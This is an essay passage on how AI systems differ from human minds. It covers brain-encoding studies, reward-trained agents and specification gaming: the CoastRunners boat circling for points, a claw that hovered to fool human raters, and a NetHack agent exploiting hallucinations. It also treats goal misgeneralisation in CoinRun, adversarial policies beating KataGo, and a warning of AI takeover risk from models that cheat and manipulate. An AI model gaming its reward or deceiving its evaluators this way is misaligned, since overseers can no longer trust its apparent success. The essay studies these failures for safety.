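In another study in May 2026, Oota and colleagues analysed the same recordings using models that received images of the games. A general vision-language model predicted activity across the whole cortex with an average correlation of 0.047. A model with extra training in operating software scored 0.045, EMPA 0.013 and DDQN 0.005. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so 0.047 corresponds to about 0.2 percent. Much of the rest is noise, but how much is unknown because there is no noise ceiling for these recordings.

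The size of the gap also depends on the analysis. Brain recordings change slowly, so neighbouring measurements are alike whatever the player is doing. When Oota and colleagues corrected for this, EMPA's score rose to 0.024, while the models scored between 0.030 and 0.035. The models' lead shrank to about 0.01 or less but remained statistically significant. Restricting the analysis to places where prediction worked best also narrowed the relative difference. There, the models scored 0.131 and 0.127 without a written prompt, compared with 0.112 for EMPA and 0.094 for DDQN.

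These are weak baselines. Oota and colleagues represented EMPA by eight numbers, including a measure of surprise, but DDQN only by how often it chose each action. They didn't fully control for button presses, so some of the match in motor areas could reflect pressing a key. The models chose the same moves as the players 18 to 36 percent of the time, depending on the game, when guessing would have given 20 to 25 percent.

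Models matched brain activity better when asked what to do next, or to analyse threats and goals, than when asked to describe colours or given scrambled words. The improvement was larger in frontal and movement-planning regions than in early visual areas. This suggests that the match depends partly on information relevant to playing the game, not just on what is on the screen.

Networks trained on reward alone can also match brain activity. *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* compared three networks related to DDQN with people playing arcade games in a scanner, and found similarities in their representations and in how they processed information in stages. The two studies from May therefore support only the conclusion that broad training on human data produced a better match than training from scratch on a few games.

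### Other explanations for the gap

The language models were far larger than the reward-trained agents, which might explain their advantage. Among the language models, however, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) matched brain activity best, ahead of DeepSeek V3.2, which has 685 billion. Size mattered more for playing, as the smallest Qwen model solved 11 percent of levels and the largest 55 percent. Oota and colleagues also reduced their models' activity to eight numbers, as many as for EMPA, and the models still scored higher. These results don't completely rule out size as an explanation, because neither study included a reward-trained agent as large as the language models.

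The input format might matter too, but it can't explain the result on its own. Botos and colleagues gave the reasoning models text, while people saw a screen and the reward-trained agents received a grid with a separate layer for each type of object. Oddly, text produced the best predictions in visual areas. But the untrained language model received the same text and did badly, and Oota and colleagues' models also did better than their rivals with images as input.

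Earlier exposure to games is harder to dismiss. Three of the games imitate well-known ones, including *Lemmings* and *The Legend of Zelda*, and the full rules and layouts have been available online. The reasoning models' training data may have included information about these games. Replacing object names with colours makes a game harder, but not impossible, to recognise. In the main results, the models also received a general description of such games and hints about how to discover rules. People also had an advantage, since most adults know what a video game is.

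The variety of the training may matter more than exposure to particular games. The language models had trained on an enormous variety of material, whereas each reward-trained agent had practised a handful of levels. To separate the effect of human data from that of variety, researchers could train an agent by reward on thousands of different games and then test it on these. If it learned new games as quickly as people and predicted their brain activity as well as a language model did, human data would be much less important than it now appears.

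All of these games also lack realistic physics. A square moves one place at a time, nothing slips, and no limb keeps swinging after the player releases the key. The experiments support Cannell's view that learning from what people write makes a network more like a human mind, but they can't show what a machine would gain from having a body.

### Do actions and words lead to the same representations?

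Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, tested whether an agent that acts comes to encode things as language models do. The agent operated in a simulated room with coloured balls, boxes and keys. It was given 108 instructions, such as "pick up the blue key", which combined six command phrases, three objects and six colours. It learned from 10,000 demonstrations by a program that could already follow the instructions, and succeeded in 85 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the task.

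Milano and Nolfi then gave the same 108 sentences to several language models. They compared the encodings using the neighbour score that Huh and colleagues had applied to pictures and captions, but with 15 neighbours per sentence instead of ten. The agent's encodings overlapped with those of three modern language models by 0.70 to 0.73. Those models' encodings overlapped with one another by 0.83 to 0.93, and random encodings overlapped with the agent's by 0.13.

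A comparison of shorter lists of neighbours shows that the agreement is coarse, so these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that action and language lead to the same representations. The figures below come from the study's detailed results, which are slightly lower than its headline ones. They include BLIP, a model trained on images and captions that also matched the agent well.

| Length of list, k | Overlap between agent and models | k/21 |
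|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 to 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.24 to 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.46 to 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 0.66 to 0.70 | 0.71 |

The last column shows the overlap expected if two systems agreed on a pool of 21 sentences similar to the one in question, but ordered the pool independently. Each sentence on one system's list would then have a k in 21 chance of being on the other's. The expected overlap is very close to the observed overlap. The systems apparently agree on which sentences are roughly similar, but hardly at all on which are most similar.

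The instructions themselves could produce this kind of agreement. Every system encoded the same English sentences, many of which share words. Each colour and each command phrase appears in 18 sentences, so systems that grouped sentences by their words could form pools of about the right size. Milano and Nolfi showed that the overlap was greater than chance, but they didn't compare it with a simple count of shared words.

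Synonyms provide a better test, because "go to the red ball" and "move towards the red ball" require the same actions. If both systems had encoded each such sentence closest to its synonym, they would have agreed on the nearest neighbour for at least a third of all the sentences, but they agreed on no more than about 7 percent. At least one system must usually have placed some other sentence closer, so the overlap can't come mainly from a shared understanding of which actions the instructions require.

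The agent also learned by copying another program's moves rather than by trial and error, and some of its visual layers came from a network already trained on photographs. The study therefore shows that an agent learning to follow English commands can come to arrange those commands roughly as a language model does. An agent that learned from reward, without words, would be a much better test of whether action leads to the same concepts.

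*Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided comparing sentences but had a similar problem. The researchers took a model that recognises actions in videos and another that controls a robot arm, and trained a linear conversion for each so that matching actions would have similar encodings. On new examples, they could match the two models' encodings with more than 60 percent accuracy, and the matches were closer when the models had succeeded at their tasks. But they counted a video and a robot's movement as the same action if both had the same written instruction, which the robot model also received as input. The video model had also learned from text. The conversions could therefore have relied on traces of the instruction as well as on anything the models had learned about grasping or pushing.

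### Language models with bodies

Language models can now control robots well enough to test what happens when a system trained on human text is given a body. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that the models could complete real navigation and handling tasks by supervising a controller that could already move the robot. Newer models were also much better at turning visual and other sensor data into suitable actions. A model first trained on human writing can evidently use some of what it learned there to complete physical tasks.

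The strength of this evidence about embodied thought depends on what the model controls. In the same tests, language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, and no leading model could control a humanoid without a trained controller. Part of the difficulty is delay. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* explains that a language model responds slowly and has to send its commands over the internet, which leaves long gaps between them. A robot that is falling needs its next command sooner.

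When a language model supervises a trained controller, the model decides where to go and what to pick up, while the controller handles balance and force. The kind of feedback that trained the networks in the studies of robot arms and simulated legs never trains the language model. If such a robot chose sensible goals and walked smoothly, its goals would be evidence about what people had written down, and its walk about how engineers had trained the controller.

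Demonstrations bring human data closer to movement, and they can teach robots tasks that seem to require a sense of force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the test's designer recalls thinking that a robot would need that sense to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone, after learning from people who had steered them through the tasks by remote control. The recordings contain no force measurements, but they gave the robots enough to learn from by showing how people respond when a key sticks or a knife drags.

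A network can learn from recordings of people working when to slow down, how to hold a tool and which part of a job to do first. A robot with these human habits will be easier to predict during familiar work than one that found its own method. But it gets the habits without the experiences that led people to adopt them. Someone carrying a hot pan puts it down quickly because it hurts. A recording doesn't capture the heat, so a robot that learned from it might hurry just as much with a cold pan.

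## When reward leads to solutions people did not foresee

A robot can copy the method in a recording of someone carrying a hot pan, even though the recording leaves out the heat, but a robot rewarded for getting the pan to the table has to find its own method. It could push the pan along the floor, and that would count as success unless its designers had penalised spilling the soup. An agent trained this way sometimes finds a better method than people have, but it may also collect the reward without doing the job, or do the job throughout training while learning a different goal.

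### Why a score leads away from human methods

A reward specifies only the result, so the agent can use any method the designers forgot to penalize. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprises recounted by the researchers involved, describes a controller that adjusts the magnets of an experimental fusion reactor. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, amazing physicists who had thought this impossible. It did so partly with coils meant for another purpose. No engineer would have used them that way, because it strains the machine, but the reward did not include a penalty for strain. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team not to use it again. When the team retrained the controller without those coils, it still learned to hold the plasma.

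Learning by trial and error can also find solutions that people rule out in advance. In 2024 Batra and colleagues looked for as many ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to move, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that a gait with almost no foot contact was impossible. Simulators normally end an attempt when the humanoid's torso drops too low, but the team had removed that rule. The humanoid fell over immediately, then slid along on its hips with its torso and hands in the air. The rule was meant to save computing time and make learning easier, but it had also excluded solutions like this one.

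People avoid some good options out of convention. Libratus, a poker program that beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 when there was only $100 or $200 to win. Strong players had long avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players. The bets were extremely effective in the right situations, and they are now much more common in high-stakes games.

People also tend to protect themselves against bad outcomes, whereas reinforcement learning usually maximises the average outcome. If one strategy always earns 40 points, and another earns 100 half the time and nothing otherwise, training favours the second because it averages 50. Diplodocus, a program that Meta built for a version of the board game Diplomacy without conversation, played Germany as a naval power and left its border with France weak. This usually worked, because most French players didn't see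 a fleet as a threat. Markus Zijlstra, an expert who played against it, suspects that good players would raise their average by copying this opening, but doesn't play it for fear of ruining a game that would otherwise have gone well. Diplodocus played in a way that experts found reckless even though human play had substantially guided its training.

People also get tired and bored, while an agent has no reason to save effort unless its designers reward it for doing so, as in the walking experiments.

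### A reward that adds up wrongly

Suppose a robot has 100 steps to tidy ten toys into a box. It earns 1 point each time a toy enters the box and a 5-point bonus when all ten are inside, which ends the attempt. Carrying a toy to the box takes 5 steps, while lifting one out and dropping it back in takes 2.

The designer wants the robot to carry over all ten toys, which takes 50 steps and earns 10 + 5 = 15 points. But the robot could carry over one toy and spend the other 95 steps lifting it out and dropping it back, which it has time to do 47 times. The obvious remedy is to increase the bonus, say to 20 points:

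| What the robot does | Total with a bonus of 5 | Total with a bonus of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tidies all ten toys at once | 10 + 5 = 15 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| Carries over one toy and drops it in 47 more times | 1 + 47 = 48 | 1 + 47 = 48 |
| Drops the first toy in 25 more times, then tidies the rest | 10 + 25 + 5 = 40 | 10 + 25 + 20 = 55 |

With the larger bonus, the room ends up tidy, but the robot wastes half its time first. A better remedy is to subtract a point whenever a toy leaves the box. Taking a toy out and dropping it back in then earns nothing overall, and if later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones, the best policy is to tidy up straight away.

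A child might discover the same trick if a parent paid for each toy, but would probably get bored or feel silly, and would know that the parent wanted a tidy room. A few accidental drops that earn points are enough for the robot to find the trick.

### Moves that experts learned from

The best-known example of an unfamiliar but better solution comes from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, though Go players learn to play that move on the third or fourth. Some players thought the person placing the stones for the program had made a mistake, and staff in DeepMind's London office spent an hour or two discussing what the move was meant to achieve. The stone became part of a pattern in the middle of the board that won the game.

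AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, so the move doesn't show what reward alone can do. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. David Silver recalls in Dharna and colleagues' collection that, over 40 days, it discovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over a very long time. It then abandoned some of them for its own, which top players now study. Its learning resembled the history of human Go before going further, but it needed vastly more games than any person could play.

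AlphaZero, a related program, learned chess in the same way. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts corresponded to patterns in the program's internal activity, even though it had never seen a human game. These patterns emerged during training. This supports the idea that learners facing the same problem arrive at some of the same concepts, although the rules of chess allow far less variety than a kitchen does.

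AlphaZero also had concepts that people lacked. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted some of them and taught them to grandmasters. They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity. If z⁺ is the activity for an example of the concept and z⁻ the activity for a counterexample, then v should satisfy

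v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, the direction (1, 0) gives 3 for the activities (3, 1) and 1 for the activities (1, 2), so it separates them. Many directions will separate any given set of examples, and most mean nothing to a chess player. The team therefore kept only concepts that another AI system could learn from examples and that contained information missing from human games.

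Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve chess puzzles that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they were better at solving such puzzles. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. It had only four players, and some of their improvement could have come from practice. The team had also discarded every concept that another network couldn't learn, so the experiment shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar knowledge, but it doesn't show how much.

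Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, argue that strong chess play can diverge from human concepts. They adapted Schut and colleagues' method to a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to about 85 percent accuracy in the network's early layers, but typically with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy by the 15th of its 18 layers. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

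The researchers conclude that the network becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable, but they compared layers of one network, not weaker networks with stronger ones. The last layers have to produce a move, and they may drop a concept that earlier layers have already used, just as a grandmaster's hand doesn't need to represent control of the centre. Their other result is stronger evidence of a difference from human thinking. When they looked for the same concepts in games that began with the back-row pieces shuffled, accuracy usually fell, for example from 84 to 72 percent for well-placed knights. The network's version of the concept apparently depended more on familiar positions than a good player's would.

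### Scoring well without doing the job

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the reward as written without doing what the designer wanted. The classic case is a 2016 agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race but scored 20 percent more than human players on average.

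Putting a person in charge of the reward doesn't necessarily prevent unforeseen solutions. In a 2017 experiment, people watched video clips of a simulated robot claw and chose the clip in which it came closer to grasping an object. They saw the scene from only one angle, so the claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if the claw was holding the object. The team had to add visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

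Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, documents subtler cases in a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall. When commanded to stop, the robot crept forward. Its reward for matching a commanded speed of zero was

r = exp(−v² / 0.25)

where v is its actual speed in metres per second. At 0.2 metres per second, the robot still earned 0.85 of the maximum of 1. Near zero the curve is almost flat, so any small advantage of moving is enough to outweigh the loss. Suppose that stepping forward makes balancing easier, and that this is worth 0.4v in other rewards. At 0.05 metres per second, the robot loses 0.01 and gains 0.02. Bora added a cost of 1.5v, which at that speed takes away 0.075, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

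The same robot walked over rough ground with its waist twisted 45 degrees, as far as it would go, on every step. Bora had removed the penalty for turning the waist because it came from a configuration for a different kind of robot. The problem was not visible in the statistics. The twisted robot fell in 2.8 percent of attempts, compared with 5.3 percent for a corrected version, and it also earned more reward, though the two reward functions differed slightly. A real robot that walked like this would probably wear out the joint.

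In another task, the robot had to lift one leg and balance on the other. It kept both feet on the floor, so it never fell. The training program was supposed to make the movement larger only when the robot was ready, so it checked the average error across ten joints and the whole movement. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59 degrees, or about 1.03 radians. If the miss lasted for 30 percent of the movement, it would add only 1.03 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.03 radians to the average, below the limit of 0.25. The program approved every increase even though the robot wasn't lifting its leg.

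Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, and none worked. The target pose turned out to be impossible, because it put the robot's centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the foot it was meant to stand on. Once Bora made the target pose lean over the supporting leg, playing back the corrected movement was enough to keep the other foot off the floor. The agent had seemed to be evading its task, but this was partly because the designer had asked for something no agent could do. These results come from one simulated robot and one continuous line of training, so they show how such failures arise but not how common they are. The anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected can't show how common such failures are either, because people submitted them for being surprising.

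Learning from people first does not reliably prevent specification gaming. In 2022 OpenAI trained an agent on videos of people playing *Minecraft* and then rewarded it for obtaining items. The agent found a glitch that let it get an item without making it. The item was useless, so the agent never went on to make better tools. A version trained only on the first few minutes of human games, in which people nearly always make basic tools properly, avoided this problem, apparently because its human habits were strong enough to last until it reached the larger rewards.

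In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained an agent to play the dungeon game *NetHack*, partly using a language model's judgements of what looked like progress. The agent's task was to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. Instead, it stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster keep changing its appearance. When a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the software recorded a success. The agent succeeded this way in 40 percent of attempts, far more than expected. Earlier agents had missed this loophole, and the researchers suspect that the language model's guidance helped this one explore well enough to find it.

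Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the claw experiment, warned in November 2026 of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) link this risk to training that produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them.

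### Learning the wrong goal

An agent can also go wrong when its reward is exactly right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Collecting the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, skilfully avoiding the enemies and obstacles on the way.

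The training reward could not distinguish between the two goals, because an agent pursuing the coin and an agent heading for the right-hand end would both have earned 10 points for every completed level. When the coin is in the middle, the first still earns 10 and the second usually earns 0. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent that behaved well in training competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, this agent loses reward through its behaviour, so the problem shows up in its score, but only after conditions change.

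More varied training helps. When the 2021 team placed the coin at random in some of the training levels, the agents missed it less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that modest variety can be enough. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level went on to collect them wherever they were. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin although it had received rewards only in the original levels. But it kept learning, without rewards, in the altered levels, which gave it a chance to notice that the coin was no longer at the end of the level, a chance that an agent meeting an altered level for the first time would not have had.

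A person learning the game from scratch would probably go for the coin, because people, like the players in Dubey and colleagues' experiments, bring expectations from outside the game, including that coins are worth collecting. The training levels give no evidence for that choice, so the agent's mistake was not unreasonable given its experience.

Varied training works in CoinRun because the researchers knew which two things to separate. A household robot's training might link hundreds of pairs of things that its designers never thought to separate, such as a clean floor and an empty room.

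### Champions with blind spots

A program can beat every human player at Go without understanding everything about the game that people do. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These opponents won more than 97 percent of their games against it at superhuman settings by leading it into serious blunders. They did not play Go well, and their strategy would be weak against people.

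The same strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, so the weakness was not limited to one program. Human experts could also learn the strategy and use it to beat these programs consistently without help from a computer.

The researchers also tested versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack, and the core weakness remained. So the extra practice did not give the program whatever protects human players from such a strategy.

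The attacking programs could practise against KataGo again and again while it stayed the same, a disadvantage that human champions never face. A person who kept losing in the same way would become suspicious, and nobody has searched as thoroughly for a human champion's weaknesses. People also have blind spots, which magicians and fraudsters exploit, but KataGo's is in the very game it plays better than any human, and competent human players don't share it. Its win rate against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness. Programs that learn by playing against themselves mostly see positions that strong opponents would choose, so they may get little practice with positions that arise only from bad play.

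### Surprises that people later understood

Many unfamiliar solutions make sense once someone studies them. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments from standard optical equipment and searched for complex forms of entanglement, a link between particles that has no everyday equivalent. He gave it enough equipment to produce two pairs of photons, each with three possible states. He therefore expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement, but a week later the program had found 10.

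After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn worked out how. The program had arranged the light paths so that all the photons came from one crystal or all came from the other, with both possibilities in a quantum superposition. This meant that the source of the photons could also be entangled. Physicists had used a similar technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn had not known about it, and nobody had connected it with entanglement. Once they understood the idea, the researchers could extend it by hand. They also found a link to graph theory, and other laboratories have since confirmed some of the predictions that followed from it.

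Similarly, Move 37 in Go shocked professionals in 2016, but players now consider it reasonable, and human play has improved since people began studying Go programs. People can therefore understand some solutions they had never tried. Most of the failures also have simple explanations. The boat circled because the targets reappeared, and the humanoid crept forward because its reward was nearly flat around zero.

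Researchers can't always explain how a program finds its solution. In another experiment in Dharna and colleagues' collection, one program set challenges for two simulated robots and earned reward when the first did better than the second. It began to push harder against the second robot, although nobody had told it which was which. The researchers suspect that it recognised the robots by the situations they got into, but they never fully established how. Even when people can explain a problem, they can't always fix it. People understood KataGo's weakness well enough to exploit it themselves, but training the program against it did not remove it.

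## Why hard-to-anticipate thinking is a safety problem

A blind spot that only loses a game for a Go program can injure someone in a machine that drives, lifts or cooks, if people use the machine where the blind spot matters. People usually decide where to use a machine after watching it do a few tasks, and they guess what else it can do from what they know about other people. They can safely assume that a colleague who solves a hard equation can also add up a bill. The same assumption may be wrong for a machine that doesn't think like a person, and watching it do a few tasks may not reveal the blind spot.

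### Guessing from a few answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe the problem with a formula. Let h(x | f) be the probability that people give question x to model f, and let t be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The model's performance in use is then

performance = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

A model that beats another on the same exam can do worse in use, because people choose what to ask each model based on what they believe it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users notice the first model's limits and give it only arithmetic, so it is always right. They assume the second can do all three, because a person who knows multivariable calculus also knows single-variable calculus. If they give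 it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong.

To study how people make such guesses, the team ran an online survey. Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks in standard AI tests. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the team increasingly chose pairs that seemed likely to change it. A small language model trained on the results could predict fairly well when people would change their minds. It predicted that wrong answers change people's minds more often than right ones. In one example, failing an easy question about colour lowered expectations for a hard chemistry question but passing it made little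 difference, which is a sensible way to judge a person.

The team then compared these predicted beliefs with eight language models' actual answers. A right answer scores b and a wrong one scores α(1 − b), where b is someone's belief that the answer will be right, and the scores are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A higher α represents a more cautious user. With α at 1, which represents someone who uses a model whenever it is more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. With α at 99, which represents someone who wants to be 99 percent sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392.

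Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. The ranking is weak evidence for this, because the gap is tiny, comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and depends on predicted beliefs. The size of the scores is more worrying. When α is that high, the score is roughly people's average doubt about the wrong answers, so they would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62 percent chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61 percent. Those models are now obsolete, but the way people draw inferences has probably changed less.

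*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested one such habit, the assumption that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI. On 414 school mathematics problems, people solved 67 percent on average and ChatGPT solved 82 percent. A problem's difficulty for people did not predict whether ChatGPT solved it, but the 911 participants asked to predict ChatGPT's success still expected it to do worse on the problems people find hard. Human difficulty affected their predictions about half as much as it affected those of participants predicting another person's success, when it should not have affected them at all.

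In a second experiment, the researchers measured how much this habit lowers performance. People solved 78 percent of a set of easy problems and 23 percent of a set of hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. Giving the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI would solve 72 percent overall, compared with 66 percent for the AI alone. Participants made 60 practice decisions and saw the result each time. Even so, 34 percent of those who had worked with an AI that had a name and a human-like manner then gave it every problem, compared with 15 percent of those who had worked with an AI presented as a black box. They had apparently seen the AI do better on the hard problems and inferred that it must be better on the easy ones too.

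The same habit can make people reject a good machine. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some useless answers from a chatbot that usually gives good advice. Of the parents who saw answers that missed the point in ways a person might have, 49 percent later asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those who saw misunderstandings no reasonable person would make.

Experience corrects such beliefs slowly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people changed their beliefs about an AI in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. For example, someone who should have gone from 80 percent confidence to 60 would have stopped at about 70. Participants handed decisions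 to the AI more often when they were more confident in it.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found less of a problem. In its experiment, 577 people saw an AI tool draw diagrams and fail on one, three or five of ten tasks. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that would earn them 50 cents if the tool succeeded. More failures lowered the average bid, from 27 cents to 24 and then 21, but failures on easy diagrams did not lower it significantly more than failures on hard ones. This may be because the pattern was easy to see. The ten tasks ran in order of difficulty, so a participant could notice that the tool failed on simple diagrams and plan around it. That would be harder with a kitchen robot,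 whose tasks won't come in order of difficulty.

### What people learn from watching a robot

People watching a robot seem to pay more attention to how smoothly it moves than to whether it has understood the job. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the bin. Before each video, they bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence. Together, the bet and the rating gave a score from −5 (full confidence in the coin) to 5 (full confidence in the robot).

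| What the robot did in the first video | Average change in the score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
| Reached for the bottle and froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.67 |
| Threw away a reusable thermos | +0.19 |

People lost the most confidence in the robot that fumbled, although it did no damage. They lost none in the robot that threw away someone's thermos, and 42 percent of the people who saw that version in the original experiment counted it as a success. Some of them may have mistaken the thermos for the bottle. The overall difference between the kinds of failure narrowly missed the study's threshold for strong evidence, so the exact order is uncertain. But if the pattern holds, people lose the least confidence in a robot that competently does the wrong thing, which is how an agent with a misgeneralised goal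 behaves.

Even with information about a robot's past performance, people can struggle to predict whether it will succeed. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave people real results from published evaluations of three robot models on 16 household tasks, such as moving a pot from a sink to a stove. The robots succeeded about 66 percent of the time on average. Before watching each attempt, participants received some combination of success rates and descriptions of typical failures. Only an estimate of the robot's success rate on that same task made their predictions more accurate, and with it they were right 61.9 percent of the time. Predicting success every time would have been right about 66 percent of the time, though the comparison is a little unfair because the researchers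 counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. Participants were also most confident about tasks with an average success rate of only about 76 percent.

A success rate also doesn't show what happens when the robot fails. In a smaller study in a university lobby, where 14 people watched a robot put soup cans on a shelf, one person asked whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone, and another worried about a can landing on a tiled floor. Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that developers publish both common and worst-case failures, which most evaluations of such robots leave out.

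Robots that are still learning may be even harder to interpret. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people who had watched robots learn, then tested their findings with 34 more. Observers drew conclusions about a robot's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned. Any of these conclusions can be wrong. For example, anyone who watched the CoinRun agent in training would have wrongly concluded that it was trying to reach the coin.

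### Predictable and legible motion

Roboticists have worked out part of this problem mathematically for the simple case of a hand reaching for an object. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if someone who knows the goal would expect that path, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out from the path.

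Both depend on a cost C that the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of the path. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, score the predictability of a path ξ as

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

Cheaper paths are therefore more predictable. For legibility, they use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each goal G is after the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q. If all goals were equally likely beforehand, and the observer expects the hand to take the cheapest route from each point, this simplifies to

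P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(V(S, G) − V(Q, G))

where V is the cost of the cheapest route between two points. The most likely goal is the one that the hand has come closest to reaching, compared with where it started. A legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part.

Suppose that a mug and a glass stand 20 centimetres apart, and the hand starts 50 centimetres in front of the point midway between them. An observer judges which one the hand is reaching for by how much closer it has moved to each, in units of 10 centimetres. If the hand heads straight for the mug, then halfway there it is 2.55 units closer to the mug than when it started, and 2.18 units closer to the glass. The probability that it is going for the mug is 1 / (1 + exp(2.18 − 2.55)), or about 0.59, so the observer can hardly tell. If the hand had swung 10 centimetres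 wider on the mug's side, it would be only 1.56 units closer to the glass, and the probability would be 0.73. The wider path is 7 percent longer and less predictable, but more legible.

Experiments with people supported the distinction. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) also found that moderately exaggerating a robot's movement made its goal clearer, but beyond a certain point the exaggeration confused people and they became less confident about the robot's intent. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, legible motion made it easier for people and a robot to work together.

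All of this assumes that the observer knows roughly what the robot is trying to minimise. A robot that learned by reward minimises whatever its training penalised, which an observer may not guess. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses a simulated taxi robot that delivers packages. The robot also gains reward for passing through recharge stations and loses it for driving through mud. Someone who expects the shortest route will misread its detours as heading somewhere else. The people in the study therefore had to learn the robot's policy before trying to predict its moves in new places. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) instead proposes using people's demonstrations, and the moments when they step in to correct the robot, to estimate what they expect. It also recommends that robots recover from mistakes in predictable ways, since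 people most need to know what a robot will do next when something has gone wrong.

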